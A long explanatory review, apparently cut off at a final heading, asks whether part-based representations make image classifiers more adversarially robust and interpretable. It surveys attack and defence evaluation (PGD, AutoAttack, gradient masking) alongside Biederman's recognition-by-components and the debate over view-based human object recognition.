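# Do part-based representations make neural networks more robust and easier to understand?

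## What the claim says and how it is tested

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label such as "lion" or "truck". Its designers usually supply only pictures and labels, and training determines which internal features the network uses. A part-based representation is an internal description that marks an object's parts separately, such as a lion's head, body and tail or a truck's wheels and cab. The idea of building one into a machine comes from vision science, mainly from recognition-by-components, Irving Biederman's theory that people identify an object from simple parts and their arrangement.

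Researchers who build part-based networks hope for three benefits, and a network could have any of them without the others. They expect these networks to resist adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to the input that cause errors) better than ordinary networks do. They also expect them to generalize more systematically, handling new combinations of things that appeared separately in training. Finally, they expect them to be more legible, so that a person can tell from the network's internal states what it computed, and can check that account. In *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) surveyed a broader group of methods, which add prior knowledge or brain-like structure to networks, and concluded that they improve explainability, adversarial robustness and learning from little data.

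### Four things "part-based" can mean

The predictions are more or less plausible depending on what the parts do inside the network. In the weakest kind of part-based network, part labels serve only as extra supervision. People outline the parts in the training images, and the network learns to predict those outlines as well as the class. Li, Liu and colleagues built a model of this kind in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), with auxiliary layers that add no parameters or computation after training. Such a network has learned something about parts, but its final decision need not depend on them.

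A stricter design bases the decision only on the parts. A part segmenter labels each pixel as wheel, door and so on, and a later stage receives only the resulting map. As Li and colleagues describe them, ROCK and the two-stage models of Sitawarin and colleagues work roughly this way. ROCK uses a "judgment block" to turn the predicted parts into a category. In this design, a strange texture in the background can change the answer only by changing the part map. But the segmenter is itself a neural network, and an attacker can target it.

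Part labels are expensive, so other designs have the network find recurring pieces without them. Most capsule, slot and prototype models work this way. The pieces the network finds may not match anything a person would call a part, which can make it much harder to understand.

Finally, a model can represent the relations between parts explicitly. A cup and a bucket may both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, with the cup's handle at the side and the bucket's over the top. A model can tell them apart if it holds a structural description, which lists the parts and their spatial relations, but not if it only checks which parts are present. This sense of "part-based" gives the best reason to expect systematic generalization, because the same parts and relations can form objects that were not in the training data. A model can be part-based in several of these senses at once, and a result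 for one sense is little evidence about the others.

### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the standard definition of an attack. For an image $x$ with correct class $c^*$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

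An attack succeeds if the network mislabels the perturbed image and the change stays within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, measured with a chosen norm. Under $L_\infty$, the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to about 3% of the brightness range. Under $L_2$, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. A patch attack instead limits the area, so the attacker can change the pixels in one small region freely but no others. A threat model combines such a limit with an assumption about what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs.

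The basic white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips whatever has left the budget or the valid brightness range:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\Pi$ is the clipping. The attacker repeats the step, often 20 or 100 times.

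Adversarial accuracy is strictly defined as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Evaluators can't search every possible perturbation, so they report the share of images on which their attacks failed. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this number is only an upper bound, since a stronger attack may succeed.

To make results comparable, most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one pushing the image away from the right class and the other towards particular wrong classes. FAB looks for a minimal change that moves the image into another class. Square Attack is a black-box search that alters square regions at random and needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified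 only if all four attacks fail. *RobustBench*, the main public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers also invite attacks designed for individual entries, because defenders can tailor a defence to a fixed test.

The defence that has lasted is adversarial training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it as a contest between two optimizations:

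$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i\big).$$

The inner step of adversarial training, usually a few rounds of PGD, finds a damaging perturbation for each training image. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network classifies the perturbed image correctly. According to cited estimates, this takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training.

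TRADES, a variant that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates two aims which this formula merges. Its loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

The cross-entropy term (CE) trains the network to classify the clean image correctly. The second term penalizes any divergence (KL) between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, whether or not either is correct. Raising $\beta$ makes the output more stable under perturbation but usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat.

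Robust models are considerably less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a closely related architecture. On average, the robust models lost 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and much larger pictures. A part-based network that gained a few points under attack but lost ten on clean images would be of doubtful benefit.

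### Defences that only look strong

Most strong attacks follow gradients, so a defence can score well by making gradients useless, which is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer leads towards them. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) recounts that Athalye and colleagues found three forms of masking: shattered gradients, where a step in the computation has no usable derivative; random gradients, which change from one run to the next; and gradients that vanish or explode. They also showed how an attacker can get around these problems by substituting a smooth approximation for the broken step when computing the gradient, averaging over the randomness, or rewriting the problem in other variables.

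Part-based models risk this problem whenever they make a hard choice, such as "this region is a wheel", before they classify. Li and colleagues warn that ROCK's measured robustness may be too high because the model contains a non-differentiable process. The classifier in Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) has the same problem because it makes a discrete choice while forming its class prototypes. A standard gradient attack would have overstated its robustness, so Wang attacked several surrogate models, including the underlying ordinary classifier, and looked for the worst case.

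A few signs can warn evaluators that an attack is failing. Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, since the white-box attacker knows more; *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) uses that comparison to diagnose masking in two earlier defences. An attack with no effective limit should also drive accuracy to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one network kept 16% accuracy against an attack that could change every pixel completely, which meant that the attack was failing.

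The surest check is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how much difference it can make. The defence in question feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers through an unusual voting rule. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A plain PGD attack with 500 steps brought that down to 54.0%. Replacing the voting rule with a simple average while constructing the attack, then applying the result to the real defence, brought it to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness gave 27.5%, and a handful of further refinements 11.3%. (Attackers make mistakes too: an early version of this evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations well beyond the budget.)

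The defence had been persuasive partly because its gradients looked meaningful to people. An attack towards "cat" produced something cat-like. Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments from human vision or interpretability can help build intuition but are not trustworthy evidence of robustness. The case for part-based networks begins with an argument of this kind.

### How robust the best classifiers are

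Without a defence, a network's accuracy under attack is close to zero. Salvatore and colleagues measured an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 94.78% on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 leaderboard entry that Bunzel found in 2026 reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the leading entry reaches 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under attack. Both entries use MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations of its internal features around their mean.

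Larger models and datasets have improved robustness on ImageNet more than anything else. In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a billion-parameter network adversarially on about a billion web images and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. This still appears to be the highest published figure at that budget, though the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, used a similar method to train a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Without training on ImageNet's labels, it kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 4/255, while ordinary CLIP fell to 0%. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, nevertheless call even this "toy" version of the problem largely unsolved.

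Perfect scores may not be attainable on this test, because some perturbations within the budget evidently make images hard for people to recognize too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% adversarial accuracy. When people looked at the attacked images that the network got wrong, they also got many of them wrong.

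A high robustness score also doesn't mean that a network sorts images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images generated from its own pairs, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is chance level. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Good performance under attack therefore doesn't show that a part-based network recognizes objects as people do.

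### Testing new combinations and legibility

The usual test of systematic generalization withholds some combinations of familiar elements from training. For example, four shapes and four colours make sixteen pairs. The experimenter trains the network on twelve pairs and withholds four, chosen so that every shape and every colour still appears in three training pairs. If the network has learned shape and colour as separate, reusable elements, it should be about as accurate on the four withheld pairs as on new pictures of the twelve training pairs. The main result is the gap between those two accuracies. For objects, the elements may be parts, and the withheld items may be new arrangements of those parts. Zero-shot learning differs because it tests recognition of classes that were absent from training, and some of their elements may also be new.

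Two kinds of test are needed to show that a network is easier to understand, because an explanation can be convincing but false. Faithfulness checks test whether the explanation describes how the model computed its output. If the explanation attributes the label "bird" to a beak, the experimenter can erase or replace the beak and see whether the score changes as expected. Changing something that played no role, according to the explanation, should have little effect. User studies measure whether people who see the explanation can predict the model's answer on a new image, or notice when it is wrong, more often than people who see only the answer. Asking participants whether they like an explanation doesn't measure whether it is faithful or useful.

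### Five part detectors and a vote

The argument for robustness is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose a car classifier has detectors for wheel, door, windscreen, headlight and bumper, and recognizes a car when at least three of them fire. Each misses its part with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The vote fails when three or more miss:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.058.$$

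Five detectors that are each wrong one time in five make a classifier that is wrong 5.8% of the time.

The benefit of voting depends on the detectors missing independently. If they always missed together, the vote would fail 20% of the time, the same as one detector alone. An attacker who can perturb the whole image has good reason to make them miss together. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, changing the pixels of the wheel doesn't limit how much the attacker can change the door. If the attack raises each detector's miss rate to 0.6, the vote fails 68% of the time even with independent misses, because majority voting increases the error rate when each detector is wrong more often than right. Real detectors also tend to share their early layers, so a single perturbation can upset several at once. An $L_2$ budget makes the attack harder because the attacker has to split the budget to disable three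 detectors that look at separate regions. Splitting it evenly leaves each region with a perturbation of about 58% of the full length.

When a small patch covers one part, the vote fails 18% of the time, and when it covers two, the vote fails 49% of the time. With better detectors, which miss only 5% of the time, the failure rate for two covered parts is 14%. These figures apply if each detector responds only to its own region. In many networks, units in deep layers respond to much of the image, so a patch on the door could also disturb the wheel detector.

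So the example suggests that part-based voting should help more against local damage than against whole-image attacks. It helps against whole-image attacks only if the individual detectors are already hard to fool, which ordinary training does not achieve. A fair test of the robustness claim would therefore give the part-based network and an ordinary one the same adversarial training, and attack both with equal effort.

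## How people recognize objects: parts or stored views

A chair casts very different images on the retina when seen from above and from the front, yet people can name it from either view in a fraction of a second. Vision scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about how. Some think people find the chair's parts and work out how they fit together. Others think people compare the image with views of chairs stored in memory. The hope that part-based networks will be robust draws on the first explanation, and on the further assumption that people are hard to fool because they use parts.

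### Recognition by components

*Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) presents the best-known version of the parts account. The theory covers the first, fast categorization of a single object with definite boundaries, for example as a chair or a giraffe. It doesn't cover materials such as water and sand, which people probably identify by texture and colour, and Biederman suspected that faces are a special case too.

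The visual system first finds edges, where brightness, colour or texture changes sharply, which gives it something like a line drawing. It then picks out non-accidental properties of the lines, meaning properties that would rarely arise by an accident of viewpoint. If two lines are parallel in the image, for example, the edges behind them are almost certainly parallel in the world, because non-parallel edges look parallel from only a few positions. Biederman relied on five such properties: straightness, curvature, symmetry, parallelism, and lines ending at a common point. These stay the same through most rotations of the object, whereas apparent lengths and angles change whenever the viewer moves.

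The visual system also cuts the drawing into regions at deep concavities, the inward notches in an outline. Where two convex solids meet, the outline nearly always dips inward, so a notch is a good sign of a boundary between parts. This doesn't require knowledge of the object. People agree almost unanimously about where to divide a nonsense object they have never seen.

Each region is then matched to a simple solid, which Biederman called a geon. A geon is the volume that a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. A circle moving along a straight axis makes a cylinder, and a rectangle makes a brick. The cross-section can have straight or curved edges and one of three degrees of symmetry. Its size can stay constant, grow, or grow and then shrink, and the axis can be straight or curved. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons. Non-accidental properties are enough to tell them apart.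 A brick usually shows three parallel edges and an inner corner where three lines meet in a Y, while a cylinder shows two parallel edges and curved ends.

The last step is to compare the geons and their relations with descriptions in memory. In a drawing of a cup, for example, two parallel sides and a curved rim indicate a cylinder. Notches separate the cylinder from the handle, a thin curved piece of constant thickness. A bucket has the same two geons and differs only in where they join. The cup's handle is on the cylinder's long surface, while the bucket's is on the short one. Biederman made the same point with a brick and an arched handle, which form an attaché case if the handle is on a longer surface and a strongbox if it is on the shortest. If the cup turns a little, its sides remain parallel and its handle remains at the side, so the description doesn't change.

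Biederman also calculated how many objects such a scheme could describe. One geon can be larger than, smaller than or about equal to another (3 options). It can be above, below or beside it, a relation that Biederman thought applied to 80% of objects (3 × 0.8 = 2.4). The join can be end-to-end or end-to-side (2), and it can fall on a long or a short surface of each geon (2 × 2). The number of possible two-geon objects is therefore

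$$36^2 \times 3 \times 2.4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \approx 74{,}649,$$

and a third geon raises it to about 154 million. Biederman's generous estimate of the number of objects a person can readily tell apart was 30,000. With so much room to spare, two or three geons should be enough to identify most objects, provided that real objects are spread fairly evenly over the possible combinations. That is doubtful for some categories. Most four-legged animals have much the same parts in much the same arrangement.

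### What deleted lines and missing parts do to recognition

Several of Biederman's experiments tested whether people can recognize an object from a few of its parts. In one, 48 people named line drawings that appeared for a tenth of a second, some with parts missing. When an object that needed six or nine parts to look complete had only three or four, people still named it correctly almost 90% of the time. Colour and texture added little. People named full-colour photographs only 11 milliseconds faster than simple line drawings, and made slightly more errors on the photographs.

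Another experiment used drawings of 35 objects with pieces of the lines removed. In the "recoverable" versions, the gaps fell in the middle of lines, where a viewer can fill them by continuing a straight line or a smooth curve. In the "nonrecoverable" versions, a similar amount of line was missing, but the gaps fell at the concavities, so the remaining lines seemed to run from one part into the next. Some of these drawings also had false corners or misleading symmetries. The median error rate for the nonrecoverable drawings was 100%, and five seconds of viewing didn't help. Even people who had just seen and named the intact drawings got more than 60% of the nonrecoverable versions wrong. The error rate for the recoverable drawings was 65% when people saw them for a tenth of a second, but people named them accurately when they had longer.

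This result came mainly from lines that suggested the wrong parts, not from missing corners alone. When Biederman and Blickle deleted corners without creating misleading continuations, error rates fell below 10% at an exposure of three quarters of a second, even with 65% of the contour gone. These experiments support parts in general more than geons in particular. Biederman acknowledged that none of them tested the specific list of 36 geons, or even whether the list is limited.

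Biederman and Cooper (1991) studied what a person retains from a picture. They used priming, the improvement in naming an object that a person named a few minutes earlier. As Biederman (1992) describes in *Human Image Understanding*, they divided each drawing into two complementary halves. Sometimes each half contained alternate edges and corners from every part, and sometimes it contained half of the parts, drawn whole. After naming one half, participants later saw the same half again, its complement, or a different object with the same name, such as a grand piano after an upright one.

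When each picture had alternate edges, the complement helped as much as the identical picture, although the two had no lines in common. Both helped more than the different piano, so the benefit was partly visual and didn't come only from the word. When each picture had half the parts, the identical picture helped much more than its complement, which did no better than the different piano. People therefore seemed to have retained the parts rather than the particular lines or a general idea of a piano. In a related experiment, showing an object's largest geon by itself just beforehand gave no benefit, which suggests that a part helps only when it is shown in relation to other parts.

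Later work slightly qualifies this result. In an eye-tracking version of the test with much shorter delays, viewers who had seen alternate edges looked equally at the original and its complement at first, but then began to favour the original, which means they had kept some local detail as well as the parts.

### Matching against stored views

The rival account is based on the finding that people often recognize objects more slowly or less accurately from unfamiliar angles. In *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994) argue that people store several largely two-dimensional views of each object and match new images to them.

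Poggio and Edelman had shown in 1990 how this could work without storing every possible view. Suppose that a list of numbers $x$ gives the positions of an object's corners in the image, and that $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the corresponding lists for the stored views. The model computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - v_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and recognizes the object if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Each term is large when the image is close to one stored view and fades as the image moves away from it, at a rate set by $\sigma$. An image that lies between two stored views gets a contribution from both, so the model handles it fairly well. An image far from all of them gets almost nothing.

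The two accounts make different predictions about rotated objects. If people match images to stored views, errors should rise steadily with the distance from the nearest familiar view. If they use geons, errors should stay level until the rotation hides a part or reveals a new one, and then rise abruptly. Bülthoff and colleagues point out that level performance on everyday objects fits both accounts, because people may have stored many views of a chair. Most of the experiments therefore used invented objects.

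Tarr and Pinker taught people to name a few such objects, which shared similar parts in different arrangements, from a single viewpoint. When the participants first saw the objects rotated, their naming times and errors grew with the angle. These differences almost disappeared with practice at a small set of viewpoints. But when the experimenters introduced new angles without warning, naming times and errors rose again, in proportion to the distance from the nearest practised view. Practice had apparently added more views to memory rather than giving people a description that worked from any viewpoint.

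Bülthoff and Edelman's 1992 experiment tested the interpolation idea more directly. They showed people bent-wire objects from two groups of viewpoints 75° apart and then tested them on new viewpoints. People made the fewest errors on viewpoints between the two groups, more on viewpoints beyond them along the same arc, and the most on viewpoints along an arc at right angles to it. If people had stored a complete three-dimensional model of each object, they should have done about equally well on all three.

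### The dispute over rotation

Biederman objected mainly to the wires. Bent paper clips all consist of the same kind of segment and differ only in lengths and angles, the properties that change with viewpoint. In 1993 Biederman and Gerhardstein took ten such clips and replaced the middle segment of each with a different geon. *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (Biederman, 2001) reports that the delay caused by rotation fell to one second per 5,000°, or about 18 milliseconds for a quarter turn. Without the geons, people had made so many errors that their response times were impossible to interpret.

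Tarr and Bülthoff replied in 1995 that this proved little about normal recognition. There were only ten objects, and each had a part that identified it, so participants could learn to look for that part and ignore the rest. This strategy would fail outside the experiment, where a cone or a curved cylinder does not identify a single object.

Biederman and Bar addressed that objection in a 1999 experiment. Participants saw two unfamiliar two-part objects in quick succession and judged whether they were the same. When the objects differed, they differed either in a geon, such as a straight cylinder becoming a curved one, or in a measurement, such as the cylinder's length. Participants never saw the same sequence twice, so they could not know what to look for. Biederman and Bar also adjusted the changes so that both kinds were equally easy to see without rotation. Rotations averaging 57° then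 raised errors by 2% for geon changes and by 44% for measurement changes, where people performed below chance. This is the best evidence in the exchange that people spontaneously use the properties in Biederman's theory, although objects made of two clear geons suit the theory about as well as any objects could.

There was also strong evidence for the view-based account. In *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition*, Hayward and Tarr (1997) used objects with qualitatively distinct shapes, for which Biederman and Gerhardstein had predicted that rotation would impair recognition little or not at all. People still became slower and less accurate at both naming and matching the objects as the rotation grew. With single-part objects, performance also dropped more when the rotation changed the visible structure. A single part stays the same geon when it turns, so Hayward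 and Tarr concluded that people were responding to features of the image.

Biederman attributed some of these effects of rotation to the procedure. If the second picture is identical to the first and in the same place, nothing on the screen changes, and a participant can answer "same" without recognizing anything. That makes the unrotated trials artificially fast and the rotated ones look slow by comparison. Moving the second picture slightly on every trial greatly reduced the difference. But Biederman accepted that rotation often still has a small effect on objects with distinctive geons, and noted that view-based researchers had always found smaller effects for such objects.

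By then much of the disagreement was about how to interpret results that both sides accepted. Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, observed that recognition was independent of viewpoint for line drawings of novel geon objects but not for wires, "amoebae", doll-like figures or faces. Most researchers attributed this difference to properties of the visual system. Tjan and Legge argued that it comes partly from the tasks, because some sets of objects are harder than others to tell apart across viewpoints by any method.

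### A network that binds parts to relations

A theory of parts and relations also has to explain how a brain could track which relation belongs to which part. Suppose a network has separate units for "cone", "brick", "above" and "below". A cone on a brick switches on all four, and so does a brick on a cone, so these units can't distinguish the two arrangements. This is called the binding problem. A separate unit for every combination would solve it, but the number of units would grow enormously.

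Hummel and Biederman's 1992 network, JIM, uses timing to group the properties of each part. Units that describe the same part fire together, at a different moment from units that describe other parts. If an image shows a cone on top of a larger brick, the units for "cone" and "above" fire together, and the units for "brick", "below" and "larger than" fire together at another moment.

The network Biederman describes has seven layers. The first receives a line drawing through a grid of 22 × 22 locations, each with 48 units that respond to straight or curved line segments at various orientations. The second finds corners, axes and the rough mass of each shape. Fast links between units in these two layers synchronize the units for lines that are collinear, are parallel or meet at a point. This groups the lines into parts. The third layer has 55 units for the attributes of geons, such as a straight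 or curved axis (this version of the theory had 24 geons). Layers four and five compute relative position, size and orientation. Each unit in layer six responds to one geon together with its relations, for example a horizontal brick that is below something else and larger than it. Layer seven combines several of these geons and their relations into an object.

The JIM network could build a structural description of an object and recognize it at a new position, size or orientation, but only from simplified line drawings. Extracting clean part boundaries from photographs was much harder. When JIM processed too many parts at once, units for different parts could also fire in sync by accident, which mixed up the parts' properties. Biederman later conceded that binding by timing might be too slow to explain how people can recognize an object within a tenth of a second. Capsule networks, a later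 design, don't need timing because they keep each part's properties together in a vector.

### Hybrid accounts

In 1996, Hummel and Stankiewicz addressed the problem of speed with a model that combines the two accounts. Separating an object's parts takes time, so the model forms a structural description when a person attends to the object. It also has a faster route that works more like a stored view and doesn't need attention.

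Researchers tested this with split images, made by cutting a picture in two and moving the halves, so that a horse's front might appear where its rear should be. The parts are still there, but the whole no longer resembles any familiar view. Split images made later recognition easier only when people attended to them, while intact images helped even when ignored, as the hybrid model predicts. *Object representations in ventral and dorsal visual streams*, a brain-imaging study of such pictures, found that repeating an object reduced activity in the brain's object-recognition areas even when the image was split. Matching whole views alone has trouble explaining this, because people have no stored view of a horse with its halves misplaced. However, the response also depended on the exact arrangement of the halves.

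Recordings from monkeys point to a similar mixture of parts and stored views. Biederman describes work with Vogels and others on neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for object recognition. Changing a part from one geon to another altered the neurons' activity more than changing its measurements did, even though the geon changes altered the image less. Other experiments found neurons in this region whose preferences depended on training with particular objects.

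Both original positions have been revised. People are sensitive to an object's parts and their arrangement, but also to the angle they see it from, particularly when the object lacks distinctive parts or they are attending to something else. Researchers still don't know how the brain combines the two kinds of information or exactly what parts it uses. The specific list of geons has much less support than the general claim that people use parts.

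### Do parts make people hard to fool?

Biederman's theory predicts that recognition is robust to accidental occlusion. Foliage in front of a car seldom makes it unrecognizable, because the leaves would have to cover the concavities and also leave line ends that join up misleadingly, which random clutter hardly ever does. An attacker, however, can choose what to cover. The nonrecoverable drawings were in effect a targeted attack on people's ability to find parts. People could identify almost none of the objects, even though they could cope with as much deletion elsewhere in the drawing. So a system that recognizes objects by their parts can be robust to accidental damage and still do very badly in the worst case.

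Those deletions were easy to see, but the usual attacks on networks make only faint changes. Testing whether faint changes can mislead people is harder, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. Researchers instead make adversarial examples against networks and check whether they affect people too.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether image perturbations that fool neural networks also mislead people. They gave each of ten networks an extra stage that imitated the blurring of the eye's periphery, then built perturbations that fooled all ten. Participants saw each image for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a masking pattern, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations made them less accurate. The same perturbations did much less harm when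 turned upside down before being added to the image, so the effect wasn't due to noise in general. In another condition, the picture belonged to neither class, and the perturbation pushed people's choices towards the class the researchers had chosen.

The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the viewing time was very short. People's errors shifted in the intended direction, but their accuracy did not collapse as that of undefended networks does. Some perturbations visibly weakened or strengthened object edges, which the first stage of Biederman's theory depends on.

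In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of a picture, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked a question such as which one looked more like a cat. Often neither looked anything like a cat, but people still chose the same version as the networks more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. The researchers attribute this to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to.

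A bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than a wrong label, because someone who chooses the more "cat-like" of two pictures of a vase still sees a vase. But changing pixel values by 2/255 leaves the vase's parts and their arrangement intact, so people's judgements must draw on more than a description of parts.

These results are consistent with the claim that people resist small perturbations far better than ordinary networks do. They don't show how far that resistance goes, because every attack so far was designed against networks and then tried on people. A white-box attack on a person, if one were possible, might have a considerably larger effect. The results also don't show that parts are the reason for the resistance, since people also move their eyes, look longer when they are unsure, and have had years of varied visual experience. Comparing objects from the rotation dispute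 could help separate these explanations, but neither study did this. If parts protect people, the same perturbation should mislead them more about plain bent wires than about wires with a distinctive geon in the middle.

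## Whether ordinary image networks use parts and their arrangement

An ordinary image classifier is trained without labels for parts, but it may learn to detect them anyway. For example, a network that has to tell cars from boats could learn to detect wheels, because wheels are good evidence for a car. To judge whether building parts into a network helps, researchers need to know how much ordinary networks already learn about them.

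An ordinary image network could fall short of human recognition in two ways. It might not represent parts, and instead recognize a car from the sheen of the paint and the road underneath. Or it might detect wheels, doors and windscreens but ignore where they are, so that it would classify a heap of car parts as a car. Removing texture or background can reveal the first failure but not the second, which can be revealed only by rearranging the object's parts. Researchers have often discussed both as questions of "shape", which has made some results look more contradictory than they are.

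### Recognition from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify pictures with no information about arrangement. They modified ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image in successive layers. Most such filters combine neighbouring positions, so units in late layers respond to a large area of the image. They replaced many of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which cover only one position. In the resulting networks, called BagNets, even the last units respond only to a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

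A BagNet converts each patch $x_p$ into a list of 2,048 features $\phi(x_p)$. It then uses a set of weights $w_c$ to score the patch as evidence for each class $c$, and averages the scores over all $N$ patches:

$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} w_c \cdot \phi(x_p).$$

The network predicts the class with the highest average. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the network can't use the positions of the patches. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give a network like this more evidence for "bike" than a picture of a bicycle.

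The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so a 17-pixel patch covers about 0.6% of the area and a 33-pixel patch about 2%. The correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures with 17-pixel patches, which matches AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, and for 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of the patches, so training on ImageNet gives it little incentive to learn that arrangement.

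BagNets are also unusually easy to interpret. Because the final score is an average of patch scores, a map of those scores shows exactly how much each region contributed. The most influential patches included recognizable parts, such as animals' eyes and legs and flamingos' beaks. But the network identified book jackets by the text on them, and the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Training on category labels had led the network to detect some parts, along with other features that tend to appear in the same pictures.

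Brendel and Bethge found that some ordinary networks hardly used the arrangement of parts, although they could have. They scrambled pictures with an algorithm that keeps the statistics of local features but changes the layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, another common convolutional network, fell from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. The algorithm matches features taken from a VGG-type network, so VGG-16 was especially likely to classify the scrambled pictures correctly. Brendel and Bethge also covered patches separately and then together. In VGG-16, the separate effects very nearly added up to the combined effect, as they do in a BagNet, when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant regions in more complicated ways.

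### Texture against shape

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures in which texture and shape come from different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used 16 everyday categories and transferred the texture of one picture onto the content of another. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose a category. Four networks classified the same pictures.

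The shape bias is the share of answers that matched the shape, among those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each picture has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. This network's shape bias was 81%. They also tested it on distortions such as noise and changes of contrast, none of which was an adversarial attack. It did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly all of them, but worse on blurred pictures.

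Later researchers have found several problems with the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object, so the picture contains more evidence of texture than of shape. The texture also carries some contours and colours with it. The people in the study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

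Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, so it did not depend heavily on texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. The network evidently needed shapes about as large as those that fit in a ninth of the picture, but could mostly do without their arrangement. This is what we would expect if the network has something like parts but does not use the relations between them.

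The 20 people in the study kept 76% of their accuracy when the photographs were shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid, the change that lowered their accuracy most. People and networks can often identify a photograph from one distinctive piece, so shuffling photographs is a weak test of whether either represents arrangement.

### Parts in the wrong places

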